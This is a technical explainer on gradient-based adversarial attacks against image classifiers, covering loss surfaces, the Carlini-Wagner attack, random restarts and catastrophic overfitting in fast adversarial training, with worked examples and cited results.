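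The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make every clause true at once. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where each q is an input x or, for a negated variable, 1 − x. The result is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results, so with n clauses the output reaches n exactly when the inputs make the whole formula true.

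The clause units alone are easy to satisfy, since setting every input to 0.5 gives each clause its full score. The difficulty comes from extra units meant to restrict inputs to values near 0 or 1, which leaves only isolated corners as possible solutions. Katz and colleagues used the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a very small ε, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 also meets that condition, because both terms are then zero. Requiring the expression to equal ε exactly leaves only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in this part of the proof and in another, and repaired both in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, so the result still holds.

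If NP-complete problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe, no fast attack can always find an adversarial example when one exists, however its designer chooses the steps and starting points. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output, and weights limited to three different values. But they also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a program can try every activation pattern and solve a linear problem for each. So the hard part is choosing which ReLUs should be on, and a large image doesn't by itself make the problem hard.

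The worst case reveals little about a particular network, and it doesn't show that an ordinary image on a trained network is a hard case. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, which guesses a unit's state only when it has to, on 45 networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 ReLUs and thus up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) activation patterns, yet Reluplex proved one property on 42 networks with fewer than 24,000 guesses in all. It ran out of time on a few other tasks, and these networks take a handful of sensor values as input, not images.

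### Edges and corners of the allowed set

Under an L-infinity budget, the allowed set is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. A linear margin has a single lowest value in the box, usually at one corner. But if the margin has a ridge in the middle of the box, it can have a local minimum at every corner.

Suppose an image has 20 pixels, an attack can change each by up to 0.10, and the margin is 0.595. Each pixel affects the margin independently, lowering it by 0.2 per unit of darkening or 0.3 per unit of brightening. A network needs only 40 ReLUs to compute this. From a random start, each pixel keeps moving in the direction in which it started until it reaches a limit, so the attack can end at any of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) corners, all of which are local optima. Only one corner is an adversarial example, because the margin is −0.005 when every pixel is brightened but 0.005 if even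 a single pixel is darkened instead. An attacker who tried both limits for each pixel in turn would find that corner in one pass over the pixels.

Projection can also cancel most of a step before the search reaches an optimum. Suppose a two-pixel image has an L2 budget of 0.10, and the search is at the edge of the allowed disc, at a change of (0.10, 0). If the loss rises five times as fast along the first pixel as along the second, a step of length 0.05 leads to about (0.149, 0.010). Projection moves this back to (0.0998, 0.0066). Only 13% of the step's length remains, so the search moves slowly along the edge. Under an L-infinity budget with sign steps, a pixel at its limit stays there while its slope points outward, but the others still move by the full step.

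Projection also interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner explain that clipping changes the image after the optimiser has updated it, so the next step starts from a different point than the one the update produced.

### Stops that are not optima

Defensive distillation, an early defence, makes gradients round to zero through a constant used in training. It divides the logits by this constant, which Carlini and Wagner set to 100, during training and removes the division afterwards. The network learns larger logits to compensate. In their experiments, the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. An attack that uses L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, stops on such a network as if it had found a minimum. Dividing the logits by 100 again lets this attack make progress, but the fast gradient sign method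 still fails, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

A flat spot can also come from the pixel limits. An attack can let a pixel take any value and clip it just before it enters the network, instead of projecting the image after each step. If the search pushes the pixel to 1.2, the network receives 1.0. Small changes around 1.2 then make no difference, so the gradient for that pixel is zero even if lowering it to 0.9 would help.

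An attack can also oscillate without making progress. Carlini and Wagner first tried adding the L-infinity norm of the perturbation to the loss as a penalty. This norm depends only on the pixel with the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.050 and 0.049. In each step, the misclassification term raises both changes by 0.001, and the penalty lowers the larger one by 0.002. After one step the changes are 0.049 and 0.050, after two they are back where they began, and the cycle repeats. The final version of the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, so it reduces both large changes together. Whenever all the changes are below τ, the attack lowers τ by a tenth and continues.

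### Seven losses on the same network

To test how much the surrogate loss matters, Carlini and Wagner ran their attack with seven different losses on 1,000 random cases from MNIST. Each run had 20 trials to find a good constant c, with 10,000 steps per trial. The table shows the success rate and the average L2 distance of successful attacks when pixels were kept valid by projection.

| Loss, for a target class t | Distance, easiest wrong class | Success | Distance, random wrong class | Success |
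|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.31 | 100% | 4.11 | 100% |
| Highest other probability minus that of t | 3.49 | 83% | 15.06 | 74% |
| The same, smoothed | 3.76 | 82% | 15.84 | 74% |
| 0.5 minus the probability of t | 7.53 | 100% | 7.60 | 71% |
| Logarithm of the probability of t | 1.94 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| Highest other logit minus that of t | 1.95 | 100% | 3.41 | 100% |
| The same, smoothed | 1.94 | 100% | 3.43 | 100% |

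Carlini and Wagner summarize this as a factor of three between the best loss and the worst, which they say is cross-entropy. Their own figures don't support that ranking, because cross-entropy succeeded every time, at distances about 20% longer than those of the best loss, while three of the losses based on probabilities often failed altogether. The network was the same in every row, so the poor results came from the surface created by the choice of loss.

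Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the softmax. They followed straight lines from 1,000 test images in each of two datasets to adversarial examples found by their attack. The logit of the target class rose almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability must follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the image and steep near the boundary. For one of the weaker losses, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ around the image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. Because the second is half a million times larger, no single value of c balances distance against misclassification in both places.

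The experiment also measures how much the flat spots from clipping worsen the attack. With the best loss and a random wrong class as the target, the average distance was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with the hyperbolic tangent and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

### Why gradient steps often succeed anyway

The straight-line measurement is also a reason for optimism about gradient attacks. If the logits are nearly linear between an image and the decision boundary, a search has few local minima to get stuck in. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because a gradient attack found the adversarial examples at the ends of those lines, so the sample would be missing any examples behind a ridge that the attack could not cross.

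Theory gives independent support, though only for networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved what their title states. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), extended the result to deeper networks. They consider a network with a single output f, whose sign is the predicted class. If f were linear, it would reach zero at a distance of |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ from the input x. Their smoothness condition is that the gradient hardly changes within about that distance:

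‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)‖ ≪ ‖∇f(x)‖ for every v with ‖v‖ ≲ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

A gradient step succeeds if the gradient changes little enough along the way. Suppose f(x) is 1, the gradient has length 5, and the gradient changes by at most 0.5 within a distance of 0.23. If f were linear, it would reach zero at a distance of 0.2, and a step of 0.23 straight down the gradient would take it to 1 − 5 × 0.23 = −0.15. The true value can differ from this by at most the step length times the largest change in gradient, which is 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.115. So f is at most −0.035 after the step, and its sign has flipped despite any small ridge along the way.

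ReLU networks have kinks, so it isn't obvious that they meet the condition. Bartlett and colleagues show that in a wide random network, the units that switch within a small distance have little combined effect on the gradient. The step is also short, because in high dimensions a random gradient is almost perpendicular to the input, which makes f(x) small compared with the product of their lengths. For an input with d values, the required change is on the order of 1/√d of the input's length. That is about 2% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, before including constants that grow with the depth of the network. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for two-layer networks with other activation functions.

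This doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because the weights in that proof encode a formula, and random weights almost never would. The theorem requires a fixed depth, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that some very deep random networks compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. They also leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity.

Near-linearity is more doubtful for robust networks, because the gradient has to stay steady all the way to a more distant boundary. In the Reluplex experiment, adversarial training increased the mean minimum distortion about fourfold, and a surface that is nearly linear over a distance of 0.04 may curve considerably over 0.17. This would also fit the experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, where PGD missed a larger share of adversarial examples at larger budgets, although they had trained those networks for provable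 robustness.

### How adversarial training changes the surface

An attack changes the input while the weights stay fixed, so the local optima it can get stuck in are those of the loss as a function of the input. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the loss as a function of the weights, which change during training, so its main results bear on attacks only indirectly.

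Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input within the budget, and that input can jump when the weights change slightly. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, an input of 1.0 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is the largest one allowed when θ is positive and the smallest when θ is negative. At θ = 0, the slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 with a budget of 0.6, and from −0.1 to 1.1 with a budget of 1.2. The jump grows with the budget, and in deep networks Liu and colleagues found sharper minima and less stable gradients as the budget increased. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) derives a still more "craggy" loss surface, also over the weights, for networks with units such as ReLUs.

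In one experiment that does concern the input side, they shifted the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network slightly in two opposite directions and compared the adversarial examples that PGD found for each version. The perturbations were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but very different when they moved along the direction in which the loss curves most. One explanation is that many images have several adversarial optima of similar quality, and a small change in the weights changes which is best or which one PGD reaches.

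Liu and colleagues also provide more direct evidence by testing their networks with several attacks. On a small MNIST network trained with a budget of 0.4, PGD with 100 steps produced an error rate of 10.9%, while Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients, produced 19.6%. The network misclassified 1.6% of the images without any attack, so PGD missed at least 48% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable to attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, PGD did better than Square Attack, producing an error rate of 55.0% against 50.6% on a residual network with 18 layers. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always make gradients misleading, but something in the MNIST network's loss surface hindered PGD. These figures don't show whether the cause was local optima or weak gradients.

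### Smooth attack paths and robustness

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether an evaluator can judge the loss surface from the path an attack takes across it. He used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and trained one ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each network, he recorded 20 steps of PGD from one random start on each of 3,000 images, and measured robust accuracy separately with three restarts.

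| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Similarity of successive gradients early in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% | 0.758 |
| 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% | 0.198 |

The last column is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Of the two networks, the one with the steadier gradients collapsed at the larger budget. The average loss rose smoothly on both networks and ended at similar values, 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that a smooth path doesn't indicate robustness. The number of steps before an image was misclassified separated the networks more clearly than the loss did.

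The comparison of losses is weaker than it looks. Durgule plotted the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have almost the same robust accuracy, so we would expect similar curves. The large difference in accuracy appears only at 0.2. The result for gradient directions is more informative, but it comes from one dataset and one network design with two convolutional layers.

Unsteady gradients are ambiguous because they can also make an attack fail. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning have smaller input gradients than models trained on labelled examples, and that these gradients change direction more between PGD steps. Successive steps then partly cancel out, so the attack makes less progress in the same number of steps. Durgule's more robust network also has unsteady gradients, and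 he didn't test it with stronger attacks, so some of its 68.2% may come from images on which PGD failed for this reason.

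## Why can the first steps lead away from the nearest adversarial example?

The gradient at an image gives the direction in which the margin falls fastest over a very short distance. The nearest adversarial example may lie in another direction, because its position also depends on how far the margin has to fall and how it changes farther from the image. When an attack starts at the image, only the gradient there guides its first step, and that step can determine which local minimum the attack reaches.

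### A ridge between the image and the nearest boundary

Let x be the position on a line through the image, in arbitrary units, with the image at x = 0. Suppose the margin along this line is

m(x) = min( 1 − x/2, 1.5·(1 + x) )

At the image, the first expression is 1 and the second is 1.5, so the margin is 1 and its slope is −0.5. Descent therefore moves right, where the margin falls to zero at x = 2. To the left, the margin first rises to a ridge of 1.125 at x = −0.25, then falls three times as fast as on the right and reaches zero at x = −1. Descent thus reaches the boundary at a distance of 2 instead of the nearest one, at a distance of 1. With a budget of 1.5, PGD from the image would stop at x = 1.5 with a margin of 0.25, although the margin at x = −1.5 is −0.75.

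Two quite different models can have this margin. One is a linear classifier with three classes. The correct class has a logit of 0 everywhere, class A has x/2 − 1, and class B has −1.5 − 1.5x. The ridge is the point where A and B tie for second place. At the image, A is the runner-up, so an untargeted attack on the margin moves right, toward A's boundary. B's boundary is closer, and this can be calculated before the first step. Dividing each class's deficit by the size of its slope gives a distance of 1/0.5 = 2 for A and 1.5/1.5 = 1 for B. An attack aimed at B moves left from its first step, which is why attacks run against each class in turn can find closer examples than a single untargeted run.

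The other model is a network with two classes and one hidden ReLU:

m(x) = 1 − x/2 − max(−0.5 − 2x, 0)

At the image, the ReLU's input is −0.5, so the unit is off and contributes nothing to the gradient. It switches on to the left of −0.25, where it makes the margin fall instead of rise. Deleting the unit would remove the adversarial example on the left without changing the margin to the right of −0.25. An attack that computes only outputs and gradients near the image therefore gets the same values with or without the unit. Choosing a target doesn't help, since there is only one wrong class. The attack has to start beyond the ridge or take a step that crosses it.

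### Cross-entropy follows probabilities, not distances

An attack on the margin follows only the runner-up, whereas cross-entropy responds to every wrong class. The first section gave its gradient as (p_y − 1)·∇z_y plus the sum of p_i·∇z_i over the wrong classes. Because the probabilities add up to 1, p_y − 1 equals minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, and the gradient becomes

∇L = Σ p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i

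Each term points in the direction in which class i catches up with the correct class fastest, and its weight is the probability of class i. If the logits are linear, the distance to that class's boundary is

(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_i − ∇z_y‖

The sum doesn't include this distance. A class's contribution to the sum grows only in proportion to its slope but exponentially with its logit, since p_A/p_B = exp(z_A − z_B). The runner-up can therefore contribute more than a class whose logit is slightly lower but whose boundary is much closer.

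Whether cross-entropy first leads toward the nearest boundary depends on the network's confidence. In the three-class example, the probabilities at the image are 0.63 for the correct class, 0.23 for A and 0.14 for B. A pulls to the right with a strength of 0.23 × 0.5, or about 0.12, and B pulls to the left with 0.14 × 1.5, or 0.21, so cross-entropy leads to the nearest boundary, although the margin doesn't. Multiplying all the logits by 3 leaves every boundary where it was but changes the probabilities to 0.943, 0.047 and 0.010. The pull to the right is then 0.070 and the pull to the left is 0.047, so the attack starts in the wrong direction. The direction changes when the factor reaches about 2.2. At a factor of 10, A's pull is 49 times as strong as B's, and cross-entropy behaves almost exactly like the margin.

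The combined pull may also lead to a point where all classes are almost tied and the correct one is still just ahead. Cross-entropy can be higher at such a point than at an adversarial example, as in the three-class case in the first section. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that this problem grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss is about 6.9 at the near-tie, compared with about 0.7 at an adversarial example where one wrong class scores just above the correct one.

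A targeted attack largely avoids this competition at the start. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) examines the gradient of the targeted loss when the network is highly confident in a class other than the target. That class then gets nearly all the weight in the gradient, so the attack lowers its logit relative to the target's, and the other classes have little influence.

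### When the constant c is too large

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises ‖δ‖² + c·f, but the distance term ‖δ‖² does not steer the first step away from distant boundaries. Its gradient is 2δ, which is zero at the original image, so the first step follows the direction of steepest decrease in f, whatever the value of c.

If f is the margin, cut off at zero, the search on the network with one ReLU moves right and settles at x = c/4, where the two terms balance. It therefore reaches the boundary at x = 2 only if c is at least 8. On the left, c = 4/3 would be enough. With that value, the adversarial example at x = −1 is the global minimum of the sum, but descent from the image stops at x = 1/3, which is not adversarial. The binary search over c then tries larger values until the attack succeeds on the right, at twice the minimum distance.

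From the second step on, c matters. At x = 0.5, the distance term pulls the search back with a strength of 1 and f pushes it forward with a strength of c/2, which is 0.5 if c is 1 and 50 if c is 100. Carlini and Wagner attribute the harm done by a large c to early steps that are too greedy and reduce f in whichever direction is easiest, regardless of distance. By the time the search crosses a boundary and the distance term takes over, it may be in the basin of a worse example. With the smallest c that works, descent has to reduce both terms together.

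As the previous section explained, no single c suits a loss that is almost flat around the image and steep near the boundary. For the search to leave the image at all, Carlini and Wagner reason, f must fall faster than the distance grows. If the distance isn't squared, this requires

c > 1 / ‖∇f‖

With one such loss, 0.5 minus the target's probability, the attack needed an average c of about 10⁶ when c could range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Near the boundary, a c of around 2 would meet the condition.

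With a good loss, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best distance from any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. That best distance may be larger than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the network with one ReLU, choosing the smallest successful c would look perfect by this standard, because every successful c leads to the same boundary on the right.

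### What happened when researchers knew the nearest example

Checking whether real attacks start in the wrong direction requires knowing where the nearest adversarial example is. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, had found these examples in the Reluplex experiment described earlier, where the Carlini-Wagner attack exceeded the minimum distortion by about 12% on average. They examined the cases with the largest gaps. For most target classes, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example and then settled in a worse local minimum.

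If the attack did poorly on an image for one target class, it often did poorly for many others. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the nearest adversarial examples were between 21% and 47% closer than the ones the attack had found.

Competition between wrong classes is an unlikely cause, because each run was optimized toward its own target class from the start. Hidden units that are off at the image are a more plausible cause. Such a unit contributes nothing to the gradient for any target, so a single one could send all nine runs in the wrong direction. A ridge in the correct class's logit would also affect every run, because that logit is part of the margin against every target. Carlini and colleagues did not test either explanation.

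When they first moved the image a small step towards the nearest adversarial example, descent converged to that example "much more often". An attacker couldn't do this, because the direction of the step came from the adversarial example that Reluplex had already found. But the result suggests that the better basin begins close to the image, as in the one-dimensional example, where a step of 0.3 to the left is enough to reach it.

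The 2017 version of the paper doesn't mention random steps. The 2018 revision adds that taking random steps before descent did not help significantly. This finding is often the most important one for someone deciding whether to use restarts, but the paper gives no figures for it, such as the length of the random steps, the number Carlini and colleagues tried for each image, or how often descent then reached the nearest example. It also gives no success rate or step length for the directed step.

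The random steps may have been too short to cross the ridge, or there may have been too few of them. The better basin may also have occupied only a small part of the space around the image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the useful one. The experiment was also very small. It is reasonable evidence that descent can start in the wrong direction, but weak evidence about random starts in general.

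### Sharp curvature beside the image

In some networks, a random step makes a large difference. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied ImageNet classifiers trained on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. This training lowers a network's loss on whatever examples the single-step attack produces. The loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its loss surface becomes curved near the training images, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces weak examples.

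Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in an adversarially trained Inception v3 network with a budget of 16/256. The single-step attack reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss around the images wasn't flat. Adversarial examples computed on an ordinary copy even caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than examples computed on that network itself (35.6% against 26.6%).

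They therefore put a small random step before the gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(g), where g is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

They called this attack R+FGSM and set α to half the budget, so each of the two steps moves every pixel by ε/2. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images for a variant of the attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability.

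| Network | No attack | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

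On the adversarially trained Inception v3, following the gradient at the image was a worse first step than moving in a random direction. Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one raised the error rate from 58.3% to 64.8%. On the other three networks, two gradient steps were more effective. But on all four, a random step followed by a gradient step was more effective than a single gradient step, and Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth near the data.

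The random step probably worked here because the misleading region was small and surrounded the image, so almost any direction led out of it to where the gradient was more informative. But on the Reluplex network, the search had to enter a particular basin, and most random directions may have missed it. The goals also differed, since Tramèr and colleagues counted any misclassification within a fixed budget as a success, while the goal in the Reluplex comparison was to find the nearest adversarial example.

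### Random starts in single-step training

If a random step defeats this kind of masking in an attack, using one during training might also prevent the masking. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training a network on R+FGSM examples. The network classified more than 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of images under a 20-step PGD attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) had more success with a different random step in *Fast is better than free*. They started from a point drawn uniformly from the whole allowed set, took a gradient step of full length and clipped the result to the budget. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, for 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained for a budget of 8/255.

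| Training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| One step from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| One step from a random start | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| One step from a random start | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| One step from a random start | 16/255 | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | | 50.69% |

Training with one step from a random start took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven PGD steps. The networks with zero robust accuracy had been fairly robust for much of the training, but then lost nearly all their robustness to PGD within a few epochs (passes through the training set), while still resisting the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

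Complete verification confirmed that single-step training can produce real robustness. For a small MNIST network trained this way, 96.8% of images had no adversarial example within a budget of 0.1, compared with 96.7% for a network trained with PGD. The single-step network's accuracy was 99.20% without an attack and 97.53% under PGD. If the verifier finished on every image, PGD missed about 30% of the vulnerable ones, although Wong and colleagues describe their standard evaluation as using ten restarts.

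They suggested that the random start works by making the training examples more varied. A single full step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly the budget or not at all, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. Consistent with this, PGD found perturbations with more intermediate values on a collapsed network than on a robust one. The explanation also fits the failure at a step size of 16/255, which is twice the budget and so pushes every pixel to its limit from any starting point.

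Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed a rival explanation: the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. After a uniform random start, a step of size α and clipping, the mean squared change per pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the formula, which ignores the limits on pixel brightness, gives a typical change of about 7/255, whereas a plain step changes every pixel by 8/255. The single-step attack treats the loss as linear, and the error grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. Curvature in the loss is therefore less likely to make the attack fail when the perturbation is shorter. At a step size of 16/255, the formula gives the full 8/255 again, so the collapse at that step size fits this explanation too.

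To separate the explanations, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with 10-step PGD but moved every pixel change to the edge of the budget, leaving no intermediate values. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They then shortened the single step to 7/255 without adding randomness. When they stopped training before a collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% with a plain step of 8/255. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise reports no collapse at a step size of 4/255.

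These results show that variety isn't necessary and that a shorter step can replace the random start at this budget, but they don't show that length is the whole explanation. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Wong and colleagues compared their method with R+FGSM over ten training runs each. In R+FGSM, the two half-steps either add up or cancel out, so a pixel changes by the full budget or not at all. If these outcomes are equally likely, the root mean square change is 0.71ε, against 0.82ε for a uniform start followed by a full step. The longer perturbations nevertheless gave an average robust accuracy of 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, while R+FGSM averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The calculation ignores the brightness limits, which matter on MNIST because much of each image is pure black, but the difference in accuracy is large.

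Later methods raise the same doubt. N-FGSM, a remedy included in the overview in *SORA* (2026), increases the random noise and drops the clipping. Adding a full gradient step to noise wider than the budget gives a longer perturbation than the plain attack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared N-FGSM with other methods on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, and averaging three training runs. N-FGSM reached 47.8%, against 43.1% for Wong and colleagues' random start and 37.3% for the plain single step. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5%. Of these methods, the random start varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Pan and Yao kept the best version of each network from any point in training, so these figures don't show any later collapse.

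A random start prevents this problem only up to a certain budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest budget at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. They found that when a network collapsed, the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget no longer pointed in similar directions. Penalizing this difference in the training loss prevented the collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this method reached 48.0%, close to N-FGSM, but took almost three times as long to train.

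*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes training examples for which the gradient step lowers the loss instead of raising it as intended. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and adding a penalty that discourages them prevents the collapse.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network every 100 batches during plain single-step training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the single-step direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the first gradient step had become perpendicular to the direction of longer attacks.

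Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that training doesn't correct because the drift hardly affects the training loss. Along straight lines between a running average of the weights and the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness fell by 69–77%. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes instead that the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were the trigger of a backdoor attack.

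A short attack makes a collapsed network look much more robust than it is. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, but ten steps were enough to break the network.

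## How likely is a random start to land where a better example can be reached?

Gradient descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack runs it from several random points near the original image, for a fixed number of steps each. The attack draws these points uniformly from a ball around the image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. If one run finds an example at a distance of 2, the next starts lie within 2 of the image. If one of those leads to an example at 1.5, the radius shrinks to 1.5.

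Any closer adversarial example must lie inside this ball, so the rule keeps the starts in the region where improvement is possible. A start only needs to land in the closer example's basin of attraction, so whether the rule works depends on how much of the ball that basin fills.

Almost every start also lies at the very edge of the ball, about as far from the image as the best example so far. This is because, in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, a ball with 99% of the radius has only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or about 0.04%, of the volume. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) uses a similar rule but places the starts at half the best example's distance from the image.

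### The chance of success after several restarts

Let p be the chance that a single random start leads to a better example. If the attacker draws every start uniformly from the same ball, p is the share of the ball from which the attack reaches one. A start fails with probability 1 − p, and r independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

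1 − (1 − p)ʳ

In the one-pixel example from the first section, the useful basin filled two-fifths of the allowed set, so a random start succeeds with probability p = 0.4. At least one of five starts succeeds 92% of the time. When p is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p restarts, because the chance that all r restarts fail, (1 − p)ʳ, is close to e⁻ᵖʳ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. An attacker needs about 300 restarts when p is 0.01 and about 30,000 when p is 0.0001.

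The probability p that a random start succeeds varies between images, so using the average p for every image overestimates how much restarts help. Suppose one random start succeeds on half of the vulnerable images in a test set. If p is 0.5 for every image, ten restarts succeed on 99.9% of them. If p is 1 for half of the images and 0 for the rest, ten restarts still succeed on only 50%. Telling these two cases apart requires more than one start per image.

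The probability p depends on the attack because the basins do. Under Carlini and Wagner's rule, p can change during an attack, because the ball shrinks whenever a run finds a closer example.

### A ridge in 784 dimensions

In the previous section's one-dimensional example, descent from the image reaches a boundary at a distance of 2 and misses a nearer one on the left, behind a ridge at −0.25. Random starts would quickly solve this on a line, since a point drawn uniformly from within 2 of the image lies beyond the ridge 44% of the time. Now suppose the image has 784 pixels, the line is one of 784 directions, and moving in the other 783 doesn't affect the margin.

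For a random start at distance R, the squared movements along 784 perpendicular directions add up to R², so each averages R²/784. The typical movement along any fixed direction is the square root of this, R/28, and the movements closely follow a bell curve.

After a first run from the image, Carlini and Wagner's rule would set R to 2. A random start then typically moves 0.071 along the useful direction. The ridge is 3.5 times that distance from the image, so the start crosses it with a probability of about 0.0002. Halving R to 1 puts the ridge seven typical movements away and lowers the probability to about 10⁻¹². A directed step of 0.3 to the left always crosses the ridge. For a random start to have a one-in-six chance of crossing it, R would have to be 7, which is 3.5 times the distance to the example already found.

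When R is 2, reaching a 95% chance of crossing takes about 13,000 restarts. With the settings Carlini and Wagner used to compare losses, that many restarts would take 2.6 billion steps for one image.

These numbers are only illustrative. The example has one good basin, whereas a real network may have many, and the chances of landing in each add up. A basin may also widen away from the line, and a long step can carry the search over a ridge. The example is consistent with the Reluplex experiment, where a directed step often helped but random steps made no significant difference. That agreement doesn't show that a ridge like this one caused the result.

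Under an L-infinity budget, the chance depends on how many pixels have to move together. If only one pixel matters, a uniform random start moves it by up to the full budget in either direction, and crosses a ridge at a quarter of the budget 37.5% of the time. The chance is much lower if the good basin lies towards a corner where all 784 pixels have changed by the full budget, because a random start moves about half of the pixels the right way and half the wrong way, and these movements nearly cancel. A start crosses a ridge 5% of the way to that corner about 0.8% of the time, and a ridge 10% of the way less than one time in a million.

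### 100,000 starts for each image

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues explored the loss surfaces of ordinary and adversarially trained networks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They drew each start uniformly from the L-infinity ball around the image and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

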